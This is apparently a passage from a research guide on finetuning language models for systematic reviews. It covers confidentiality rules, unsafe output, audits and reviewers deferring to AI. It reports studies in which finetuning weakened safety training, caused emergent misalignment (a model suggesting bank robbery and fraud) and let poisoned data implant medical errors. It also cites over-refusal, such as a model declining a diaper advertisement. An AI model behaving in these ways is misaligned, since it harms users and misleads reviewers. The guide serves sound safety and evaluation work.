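In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) allows two ways to de-identify health records. An expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small, or the holder can remove 18 types of identifier, including names, exact dates and most places smaller than a state, provided it doesn't know that the remaining details could identify someone. The list doesn't specifically include occupations or diagnoses, so following it mechanically could leave the organist recognisable.

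HIPAA mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. It may not cover a university review team, but it does cover a hospital that supplies records, and the hospital's data-use agreement may forbid the team to share a model trained on those records.

### NICE and confidential submissions

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on which treatments to pay for. Its external assessment groups, which examine companies' evidence, are among those who can see unredacted submissions, according to NICE's *Principles for marking and redacting confidential information* (2023). A group that wanted to finetune a model on its past work would face the conflict between protecting confidential material and sharing the model.

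NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* makes organisations responsible for data protection, licences and security when they use AI in evidence they submit. It has no specific rule on putting confidential documents into an AI tool, but NICE's general rules still apply. Under NICE's *Developing the guidance*, an organisation may give evaluation documents to a third party only if this is necessary for its contribution and the third party agrees to be bound by the confidentiality agreement. Anyone the organisation doesn't directly employ is a third party, which seems to include an AI provider. Publishing a model that might reproduce the documents seems unlikely to meet those conditions.

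NICE also lets companies redact data that could identify a patient even without names, and figures that someone could use to calculate a secret discount. The redacted version that NICE publishes is not confidential, but training on it still raises a copyright problem, because NICE requires written permission and a signed licence for any AI use of its content.

The AI position dates from 2024, and NICE is working on more detailed rules. *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025) sets out early principles that NICE plans to add to the position, and NICE is also developing a wider framework for AI methods.

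### A team with 45 documents

Suppose a team reviewing migraine drugs has 40 published trials and five confidential study reports on unpublished trials. The manufacturers allow the team to use the reports for this review but not to pass them on. The team wants to share a model afterwards.

| Material | Train the shared model on it? | Retrieve from it? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 published trials | Yes, where licences allow, after removing stories about individual patients | Yes | The trained model, after testing; the articles only where licences allow |
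| 5 confidential reports | No | Yes, on the team's own computers | No |
| Summaries, questions and answers made from the 5 reports | No | Yes, on the same computers | No |
| Search index and record of questions asked | No | Yes, on the same computers | No, because they may contain text from the reports |

The team could also train a private model on all 45 documents if the manufacturers agreed. It would then have to train the shared model separately, starting from the original model, because later finetuning doesn't reliably erase what a model has memorised. For only five reports, retrieval is easier than training a second model, and the team can delete the reports when its permission ends.

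The published review could still give away the confidential results. Suppose all the trials have equal weight, the 40 published ones show an average change of −1.2 migraine days a month, and all 45 show −1.1. A reader can calculate the average for the other five:

(45 × (−1.1) − 40 × (−1.2)) / 5 = −0.3

The team therefore needs the manufacturers' permission to publish the combined result, however carefully it handles the model. If there had been only one confidential report, the same calculation would have revealed its exact result.

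The team should release the shared model with a warning that it lacks five less favourable trials. If the manufacturers agree, the team should also release the combined result of −1.1. Another team that wants the five reports can ask the manufacturers for them and add them to its own private collection, without retraining the shared model.

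## Does finetuning lead to inappropriate output?

Finetuning can lead to inappropriate output, and the risk depends heavily on the training data. In experiments with general models, finetuning on bad advice led to harmful answers to unrelated questions, while finetuning on sound advice almost never did. Medical models often answer a larger share of dangerous questions than general models do, and the difference ranges from slight to drastic. Nobody appears to have run these tests on a model finetuned to review research evidence.

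### What counts as inappropriate

PRISMA-DFLLM requires authors to address "inappropriate content" but doesn't define it. For a review, the term can usefully cover four kinds of text, each resembling something a review may need to include.

| Inappropriate output | Example from a tavoxine draft | Similar text that belongs in a review |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or unsupported advice | "Children aged 6 to 11 should start at half the adult dose." | "No trial enrolled children, so a safe dose for them is unknown." |
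| Demeaning description of patients | "Hysterical women tolerated the drug poorly." | "An early migraine trial enrolled women with what its authors called 'hysterical headache'." |
| Invented study | Results from a sixth trial that never took place | "A register lists a sixth trial, but its results are unpublished." |
| Dangerous technical detail | Instructions for poisoning someone with the drug undetected | "Three patients died after taking the drug with an opioid." |

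A reviewer can usually tell the two columns of examples apart by asking whether an included study supports the sentence and whether readers need it to answer the review's question. A list of banned words can't separate them, because both columns mention children's doses, hysteria and deaths. Demeaning language needs a further check, since a real study may have used it. The review can quote the term and name its source, but shouldn't otherwise use it to describe people.

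Overstated findings and personal details don't belong in a review either, but they need the separate tests described earlier.

### What review experts feared

*Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models* (Yun, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 16 experts from five countries, half of whom had each contributed to more than 100 reviews. To prompt discussion, the researchers had three models write evidence summaries given only the titles of recent Cochrane reviews. The models were ChatGPT and two trained on scientific text, Galactica and BioMedLM. Each expert read three outputs, including one on a topic they had reviewed themselves.

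All 16 experts found that at least some outputs looked like real reviews at first glance. Ten feared misleading conclusions, and eleven worried about the public getting medical evidence directly from such models. A journal editor asked who would correct the record after an error if the author was a program. Four experts expected a flood of poor reviews, because a model that learns from average reviews will copy their average methods. One clinical researcher feared falsified data presented so convincingly that "even an expert can be fooled by this".

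Of the 128 summaries that the models wrote, 107 contradicted themselves or the published review. BioMedLM's summary on calcium and vitamin D described a study of 238 women, then divided them into groups of 123 and 116, which add up to 239. The researchers also classed 63 summaries as "undesirable outputs". This category covers misspellings and texts that weren't reviews as well as invented references, so the number doesn't measure how often the models produced harmful content.

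These models were much weaker than today's, so the error counts are out of date, but the experts' concerns about accountability and convincing mistakes still apply. The main harms they raised did not include demeaning language or dangerous technical detail, perhaps because they saw only a few outputs, all on ordinary medical topics. A team that tested only for the harms raised in these interviews would miss both.

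### Galactica

Galactica is the best-known failure of a model trained on scientific literature. Its developers at Meta (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, *Galactica*, 2022) emphasised that they had used a highly curated collection of scientific knowledge rather than unselected text from the web. According to Yun and colleagues, the collection included more than 48 million papers, textbooks, lecture notes and other sources. Meta promoted the model as a tool that could write literature reviews, and opened a public demonstration in November 2022.

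Users soon got absurd results from Galactica. When asked for an article on the benefits of eating crushed glass, it invented a human study in which a glass meal reduced stomach acid the most and a wheat bran meal the least. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* reports that experts found the model biased and prone to false information, and Silicon Republic reports that testers dismissed some of its output as "pseudo-science". The developers paused the demonstration after three days (their statement is quoted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days*, 2022). Snoswell and Burgess note in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (2022) that anyone could still use the model's code.

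Good sources didn't prevent this, because the model could combine the style of a real trial report with a false premise. Scientific articles titled "The benefits of..." usually describe benefits, so an invented benefit was a likely continuation. The users were deliberately trying to make the model fail, but a reviewer might innocently ask about the benefits of tavoxine in children, which also assumes something no trial has shown.

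Galactica doesn't show that finetuning damages a model, since its developers trained it on scientific text from the start.

### How finetuning weakens safety training

Developers usually train a general model to refuse dangerous requests or respond to them safely. This safety training changes the model's parameters, and later finetuning can change them again. A review team's training examples typically pair a question with a direct answer. Finetuning on these examples makes direct answers more probable, and if none of the examples are refusals, nothing in the finetuning counteracts this.

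In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that even finetuning on common, harmless datasets could weaken a model's safety training, though less than finetuning on harmful data. A year later, results from MedSafetyBench, a test based on principles of medical ethics, showed that publicly available medical models often fell short of those principles.

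More recent studies have measured the effect. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 dangerous medical questions on subjects such as covert poisoning and lethal drug interactions, and had an AI judge identify unsafe replies. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) used LoRA to finetune small general models on 9,502 questions from medical exams and research abstracts, then counted how many of 200 harmful requests the models failed to refuse.

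| Study | General model | Medical model from the same family | Unsafe or unrefused, general | Unsafe or unrefused, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraMedical | 1.6% | 61.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Medical-Finetuned | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Aloe-Beta | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Paramkusham | Gemma-2 2B | Finetuned by Paramkusham | 1.5% | 11.8% |
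| Paramkusham | Llama 3.2 1B | Finetuned by Paramkusham | 8.5% | 13.3% |

Every medical model in the table did worse than its general counterpart, by anywhere from about 2 to 60 percentage points. Paramkusham's results suggest a modest loss of safety. They are more relevant to a review team than the other results because the training included questions about research papers and the comparison is between the same model before and after finetuning.

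Other tests also give mixed results. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests models in three-turn Japanese conversations, reports that medical finetuning lowered the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of the larger Qwen3-32B from 6.40 to 4.85. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), finetuning made several medical models less safe but consistently improved UltraMedical, which did so badly in Li and colleagues' test. The tasks were different, so both UltraMedical results could be right, and a team can't assume that a model is safe because it passed somebody else's test.

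Errors in counting refusals can also distort the results. In an earlier version of Paramkusham's study, Llama 3.2 1B appeared to comply with 70.2% of harmful requests after finetuning on legal text. The software searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed refusals that the model wrote with a curly one. The corrected figure was 10.2%.

These tests are most relevant to a team that plans to share its model, since strangers may ask it about poisons, which reviewers would rarely do. The tests also cover only part of what is inappropriate in a review. For example, a model that refuses every question about poisoning could still recommend a dose for children that no trial supports.

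### When bad advice spreads

Finetuning can also cause harmful behaviour with no obvious connection to the training data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after finetuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, science and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then finetuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts.

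Training on the wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every field, while training on the correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked how to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. This is a concern for review teams because subtle errors are also harder to spot in training data.

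To investigate the cause, the researchers separated the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million patterns and looked for those that had become more active after finetuning. They interpreted one as a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the finetuned models reduced them. So the training seems to have not only taught the models wrong facts about cars but also made them more likely to answer as a malicious character would.

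### Do sound papers have the same effect?

The best evidence comes from a November 2026 test of eight open general models, which Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, finetuned with LoRA on 13 datasets of bad answers or insecure code. For nearly every dataset, they also finetuned a second copy on sound answers to the same questions. They then tested all the models on topics outside their training, using the measure:

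Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the share of bad answers before finetuning and r′ is the share afterwards. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer is bad after finetuning. If a model gave bad answers 10% of the time before finetuning and 28% afterwards, the score would be 0.18 divided by 0.90, or 0.20.

| Behaviour | Score after training on bad answers | Score after training on sound answers |
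|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Average of all eight behaviours | 0.233 | −0.023 |

Finetuning on sound answers had almost no effect on average. The one clear exception was Ministral-3-14B, which scored 0.275 after training on secure code. The secure and insecure code training sets used different prompts, so this comparison was less exact than the others, and the researchers treat the difference as a possible complication.

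This is encouraging for a team that trains on accurate questions and answers, but it doesn't show what happens when a model is trained on whole papers. In OpenAI's experiments, finetuning on text written by people caused broad misalignment only when the finetuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. No study appears to have found emergent misalignment from ordinary finetuning on sound research papers, or to have looked for it in a review model.

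The original model makes a large difference. After training on bad answers, the average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues suspect that LoRA had less influence on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual design, so it may also learn less from good training data.

Real collections of papers also include some false results. Wang and colleagues found that the effect of finetuning on a mixed dataset depends on its share of wrong answers, but a retracted trial is quite different from an assistant giving someone bad advice. It is unclear whether finetuning on a few such papers would change a model's behaviour beyond teaching it their false results.

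*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025, *Nature Medicine*) reports that replacing 0.001% of the tokens in models' training data with medical misinformation made the models more likely to repeat medical errors. These models still did as well on standard medical tests as models trained on clean data, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

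In a review team's collection of 3,000 papers with 10,000 tokens each, 0.001% would be 300 tokens, or about a paragraph. The experiment used a far larger collection, where 0.001% was much more text, so it doesn't show that a single false paragraph would corrupt a review model.

### Better training data

As a precaution, a team should screen its sources by removing retracted papers and checking any answers that another model wrote, since subtle errors can be the most harmful. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traces emergent misalignment to particular training examples, some of which contribute more than others. Such tracing could eventually help teams decide what to check most carefully.

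Screening should remove false text but not every unpleasant subject. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) warns that simply filtering unsafe content out of pretraining data can leave a model unable to handle unsafe inputs. A review model never trained on papers about overdoses may not respond sensibly when a trial reports one.

A team can also add examples of safe behaviour to the training data, but the examples have to show the behaviour the team wants. When Paramkusham added up to 5,000 general "safety" examples, the two models that normally refused harmful requests refused them less often, by 9.6 percentage points on average. Most of the added examples were simply helpful answers. Finetuning Gemma-2 2B on this kind of data alone raised the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse from 1.5% to 24.5%.

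MedSafetyBench reports better results from training on safe replies to harmful medical requests, which made medical models safer without lowering their medical scores. For the tavoxine model, a useful example would pair a question about children's doses with the reply that no included trial enrolled children. The training set would need many such examples, covering different drugs and patient groups, so that the model doesn't just learn one sentence about children.

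Mixing ordinary conversation into the training data may also help to limit emergent misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on data that was half bad advice and half general chat. Five of the models showed negligible emergent misalignment, and the sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect by finetuning a misaligned model on about 200 harmless examples.

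Diluting bad data or adding harmless training afterwards may not fully remove misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes research by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that these repairs can hide misalignment from general tests, but the bad behaviour remained when prompts resembled the original training data. For a review model, those prompts would be reviewers' everyday questions. A team that discovers bad training data should therefore retrain without it, then test the model with realistic review questions.

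### Filters that block evidence

An output filter blocks a model's reply if it seems harmful. Similar software can check the user's question or a document before the model reads it. Li and colleagues tested several filters on their 1,100 dangerous questions and on 1,000 ordinary questions from medical exams. Llama Guard, an open filter from Meta, blocked 98.6% of the dangerous questions but also 7.4% of the ordinary ones. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked only 0.2% of the ordinary questions, but it missed more than half of the dangerous ones.

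The mistakes tend to involve subjects that some reviews need to cover. Llama Guard blocked a question about relieving breathing distress in dying patients, and another about how doctors can prevent sedatives from slowing a patient's breathing. Reviews of suicide prevention have to discuss suicide attempts, reviews of services for abused children have to describe abuse, and reviews of HIV prevention have to name sexual practices. Nobody appears to have measured how much of this evidence a filter would block in a review.

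The loss could bias the results as well as leave gaps. Suppose a team reviews 40 trials of an antidepressant in teenagers, each with 100 patients on the drug. Ten of the trials report two suicide attempts each, and the others report none. The true rate is 20 attempts among 4,000 patients, or 0.5%. If a filter blocks five of the ten papers that describe attempts, the remaining papers report only 10 attempts among 3,500 patients, or 0.29%. The drug looks much safer than it is because the filter removed half of the attempts but only an eighth of the patients.

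A filter that flags passages is safer than one that deletes them. A person can then read the original, and the team can report how many documents the filter flagged. This takes time, but it keeps the filter from removing evidence unnoticed.

Excessive caution can also come from the model itself. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a safety-trained model that refused to write an advertisement for diapers because the product was for children. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) proposes a more flexible approach, in which models are trained to give the harmless part of an answer and leave out the rest. In a review of overdoses, that could mean reporting how many people died without explaining how to make an overdose more lethal. But reviewers sometimes need the dose, so a person still has to decide whether the model has left out too much.

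### Restricting the answer

A team can avoid much of the problem in data extraction by limiting what the model can write. A form might accept only a number, a unit and a supporting quotation, or the words "not reported". It has no space for advice about children or comments about patients. Software can also check that the quotation appears in the trial report, as it does for TRoB-1.

The form doesn't prevent the model from inventing a number, and a real quotation may not support the number beside it, so a person has to compare the two. The team also can't use a form like this to write the discussion section, where advice such as the children's dose would appear. The team could write the recommendations in that section itself and use the model only to check spelling and grammar.

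## Do audits and human checks detect these harms?

Audits and human checks detect large failures and wrong numbers fairly well, but they are much worse at detecting moderate bias, rare leaks and missing evidence. These weaknesses affect nearly every safeguard described so far, because those safeguards depend on somebody testing the model or reading its output.

### Corpus bias: comparing recall

To test for corpus bias, a team sorts studies that people have already judged relevant into groups, such as open-access and paywalled. The team then compares the model's recall, which is the share of relevant studies that the model finds or keeps, in each group.

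A large gap can be detectable even in a small sample. In the psychiatric review described earlier, a pair of general models kept 14 of the 16 open-access studies but only 25 of the 55 behind paywalls. If access made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Smaller gaps need far more studies. Suppose recall is really 95% in one group and 90% in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a test at the 5% significance level, the number of relevant studies needed in each group is:

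n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The test needs about 860 relevant studies across the two groups, twelve times as many as the psychiatric review had. With 40 studies in each group, recall in the worse group would have to fall to about 73% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a review of ordinary size, finding no significant difference between groups is therefore very weak evidence that recall is equal.

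Researchers can pool reviews to get enough studies. For example, 22 reviews with 20 paywalled studies each would supply 440. This works well for a model that serves many reviews, such as LEADS. If each review has its own finetuned model, pooling tests the finetuning method, and any one model could still be much worse than average.

Audits should also group studies by what they found. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports that AI extraction captured 85–98% of the data items and was 98–100% accurate. Extraction was less complete for studies with non-significant findings, several subgroups or a lot of data. Even with overall figures that would satisfy most teams, a meta-analysis will overstate a treatment's benefit if the missing items come mostly from trials that found no benefit.

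### Social bias: changing one attribute

A team can test for social bias by giving the model pairs of inputs that differ in only one attribute, such as the patients' sex or the authors' university. *Justice in Judgment* tested general models this way, giving them the same papers with different affiliations.

Suppose the tavoxine team writes 200 short trial reports, each in two versions, one from a Swiss university and one from an Ethiopian university. The model rates the risk of bias in each version, and the ratings match in 176 pairs. In the other 24, the Ethiopian version gets the worse rating 19 times and the Swiss version 5 times. If the university made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. An even split would have meant that the model's ratings were unstable, but it would not have been evidence of bias against either university.

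If one side is favoured in three out of four pairs whose ratings differ, about 30 such pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the tendency. If ratings differ in one pair in ten, the team needs about 300 pairs in total. This is manageable because the team can write the reports itself, whereas the recall test needs real studies.

The attribute must be one that shouldn't affect the answer. Changing a patient's age from 50 to 70 should change what the model writes about tavoxine, because the drug did almost nothing for older patients. The team should also avoid trials from the training data, because the model might recognise the rest of the report and answer from memory.

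### Privacy: planting harmless markers

A team can measure memorisation by planting harmless text in the training data and testing whether the model learned it. Before training, the team adds a random code, such as "file 402917", to one of the documents and generates 999 similar codes that it doesn't use. After training, it gives the model the text that came before the planted code and ranks all 1,000 codes by the probability the model assigns them. If the model did not memorise the code, the code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

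The rank can be turned into a score, usually called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of codes / rank)

A code ranked first among 1,000 scores about 10, and one ranked 500th scores 1. A team would plant some codes once and others in many documents to measure how much repetition matters. This would be especially useful for a training set with eleven wordings of every question.

Luo and colleagues raised the problem that a model can often guess an email address from a person's name. Random codes avoid this because nothing in the surrounding text helps a model guess a code such as 402917. The developers of TRAP used a similar method when they hid secrets in their training data.

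However, a code is very different from a patient's story, so the tavoxine model might rank every code poorly and still describe the church organist in different words. The position of the code also matters. Szep and colleagues found that models rarely learned the names in document headers, so a team that put all its codes there might wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

A team also has to plant the codes before training, so it can't use this test on a model that someone else has already trained. It can test such a model with the EZ score, described earlier, if the original model is available for comparison.

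### Inappropriate output: a fixed set of prompts

To test for inappropriate output, the team writes a set of prompts before seeing any of the model's answers. It gives the same prompts to the original model and every finetuned version to check whether finetuning made the output worse. Some prompts should be ordinary review questions, and others should contain a false assumption, such as a request for the benefits of tavoxine in children. The set should also include questions about deaths or suicide attempts that the model ought to answer, because a model that refused everything would otherwise pass.

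Suppose the model gives no bad answers to 300 independent prompts. The highest failure rate, p, that is still reasonably compatible with this result comes from:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

After 300 prompts without a failure, a team can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If other researchers put 10,000 similar questions to the shared model, a 1% rate would mean about 100 bad answers. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure. Likewise, a privacy leak rate of up to about 1% is still plausible after 300 attempts without a leak.

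This limit assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 300 prompts are 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the model responds the same way to all ten, the team has effectively run only 30 tests and the limit is about 10%. Even 3,000 independent prompts provide little reassurance about kinds of questions nobody thought to include.

### Using another model to mark the answers

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so researchers often have another model mark them. In the student-dashboard experiment, Susnjak and colleagues used GPT-4 for this and compared its marks with those of human raters. The correlation was 0.65–0.74 on one of its two marking scales and 0.49–0.60 on the other, which means GPT-4's marks accounted for roughly 42–55% of the variation in the human marks on the first scale and 24–36% on the second.

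Marks of this quality can separate methods that are far apart, such as finetuning and the basic retrieval system in that experiment. They are too rough to confirm the 1.5-point difference between NEFTune and LoRA, or to decide whether a particular answer can go into a review. Correlation also doesn't detect leniency, because a marker that gave every answer one point more than the human raters did would still correlate perfectly with them.

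GPT-4 also wrote most of the reference answers. If it misread a paper, a human or automated grader using its reference answer would accept an answer that repeated the mistake.

Current models may well mark better than GPT-4 did, but rare failures would still be hard to measure. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are bad, and the marking model catches eight but also wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It flags about 58 answers, which suggests a failure rate of 5.8% when the true rate is 1%. The model is still useful as a filter, since a person can read 58 answers instead of 1,000. That person should also read a random sample of the unflagged answers, because the model missed two failures.

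### What people catch

Human reviewers make many mistakes even without AI. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* examined 329,332 decisions by 85 people and found that 10.76% were wrong. The rate ranged from about 6% to 21%, depending on the medical field and the type of question. For data extraction, Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, cite research suggesting errors in around 15% of items, most of them minor.

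A model with a human checker can extract data at least as well as people alone. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared extraction by a version of Claude, checked by a person, with extraction done entirely by people. The comparison covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies in six ongoing reviews.

| Measure | Claude plus a human checker | People only |
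|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Sensitivity (share of the data that should be there and is) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value (share of extracted data that is right) | 99.2% | 98.9% |

Claude also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. This comparison is the best evidence for human checking, because it comes from real reviews and the people who judged the errors didn't know which approach had produced the data.

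However, the last two rows show that missing data was the most common error both with and without Claude. Roughly one item in ten was missing, though the items that were present were almost always right.

A wrong number is easier to catch than a missing study. If the tavoxine draft gives 14 withdrawals in trial B, a reviewer can compare that figure with the table in the trial's report. A missing study has no entry in the draft, so the reviewer needs a separate list of studies to discover that trials D and E were left out.

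Skewed emphasis is even harder to detect. For example, the sentence "migraine days also favoured the drug" matches its source, but a reviewer has to read the whole trial report to realise that the drug failed on its main outcome. Reviewers may also reasonably disagree about how much emphasis a result deserves.

A leak can look like ordinary evidence. If the draft mentions a patient with a clotting disorder whose liver failed, the reviewer may assume that the patient took part in an included trial. To recognise the leak, the reviewer must know that the details came from an excluded case report. The review team also can't check the output other people get from a shared model.

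### Do reviewers defer to the model?

Human checking works only if people are willing to disagree with the model. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making (2026)* tested this in preregistered abstract-screening experiments with 977 students, graduates and professionals. Some participants saw an AI recommendation to include an abstract, some saw AI disapproval, and others no AI opinion. The AI's opinion strongly and consistently shifted their decisions. Journal prestige had much less influence, and mainly led people to include irrelevant abstracts from prestigious journals.

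In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled the suggestions, so they knew which were wrong. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong figures, apparently because of the extra work. Bonus payments for good performance had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor.

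These participants were online workers, and expert reviewers may be more careful. But *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which expertise didn't fully protect radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were always right, which probably encouraged trust. A good model could encourage trust in the same way before making its first serious mistake.

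*Using RobotReviewer to assist humans in conducting risk of bias assessments*, however, found that reviewers engaged with an older machine-learning tool's suggestions instead of accepting them automatically. The clinicians who checked TRoB-1 also disagreed with it when they saw a problem, but they left uncorrected about half of the high-risk ratings it had missed.

Requiring people to approve each step may not be enough to catch these harms. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a review system that uses general models and requires users to approve the output before the work continues. After a short session, 22 of 63 users said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. The survey didn't measure their behavior, but a user with that attitude could easily approve everything.

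A team can reduce deference to the model by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. Beck and colleagues' results also suggest making flagging an error a separate job from fixing it.

The team can also test its checkers by planting errors. Suppose it secretly changes 20 figures in the model's output, and the checkers find 14 of them, or 70%. If they also find 35 real errors, there were probably about 50, so about 15 remain. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. Omissions are harder to spot, so the estimate would be too low for them. After the test, the team restores the 20 original figures.

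### The CESAR study

CESAR, the Cochrane study mentioned earlier, should provide better evidence on AI-assisted reviews. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) set out its design in August. The design comes from drug trials that test several treatments against one control group, and it lets researchers add or drop tools during the study without starting again.

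CESAR compares people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. It covers abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The researchers allocate the AI tools at random within blocks. They measure accuracy, time and ease of use, and they run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether the results change.

Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and has five more in reserve. Gartlehner, the lead investigator, discloses in his slides, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, that one of his employers, RTI International, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He has no personal interest in either company.

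The error analysis may be the most valuable part of Cochrane's AI study. The researchers will trace how mistakes affect the meta-analysis and the reviewers' certainty in the evidence. Gartlehner says in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that no study has measured this before. The analysis could show whether a tool with few errors makes them where they would change a review's conclusion.

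CESAR has no published results yet, as far as is known. In September, Cochrane (2026) wrote that it expected findings later in the year. CESAR won't cover leaks or inappropriate output, and it is small for a comparison between groups of studies. If each of 15 updates had 20 relevant studies, there would be 300 in total, fewer than the 430 needed in a single group to tell 95% recall from 90%.

### How good are the published tests?

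Most published tests of language models in reviews leave out information that readers need to judge them. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies from before December 2025, covering 440 review tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, completeness of reporting averaged 0.52 overall, but only 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about a protocol.

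The most worrying result is that researchers reported locking the test set before they started adjusting the prompt for only one of the 440 tasks. Locking it prevents them from adjusting the prompt until it does well on the test set, which would make the final score too high. Others may have locked theirs without mentioning it, but a reader can't tell which scores to trust.

The studies' claims were fairly cautious, but cautious wording doesn't correct an inflated score. Researchers said a model was ready for practical use in 47.5% of the tasks, nearly always with qualifications.

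No team appears to have published all four audits for a finetuned review model. The published tests of the student-dashboard models, LEADS, the computer science screening model and TRoB-1 mainly measured how well the models did their tasks. A team may have run some of the audits privately, but people deciding whether to use its model can't rely on unpublished results.

### What each check costs and who could run it

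The costs below are rough estimates. They assume two minutes to read an answer and 30 seconds to check an extracted item.

| Check | Main cost | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall by group | Finding about 860 studies that people have already judged relevant | An organisation with many finished reviews, such as Cochrane |
| Matched inputs | Writing 300 pairs and running the model 600 times | Anyone who can question the model |
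| Planted markers | A few hours of preparation before training, then an automated test | The team that trains the model |
| Fixed prompts | About 10 hours to read 300 answers | Anyone who can question the model, with an expert in the topic to judge the answers |
| Human check of extracted data | About 78 hours for 9,341 items | The review team |

The recall test is practical only with existing reviews. Without them, if 2% of records are relevant, as in the computer science review, people would have to screen 43,000 records to find 860 relevant studies, which would take about 360 hours at 30 seconds per record. A drawback of using existing reviews is that the model may have seen their lists of included studies in pretraining.

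Planted markers take little effort to add, but an outsider can't add them after training, so a journal or funder that wants this test has to ask for it before the team starts. Someone independent could choose the markers and keep the list, so that the team can't remove them or report only the ones the model failed to learn.

Tests with real confidential documents are harder to give to an outside auditor, who would have to read the material the team is trying to protect. The hospital or company that supplied the documents could run those tests instead, since it already has the text and has a stronger reason than the review team to look for leaks.
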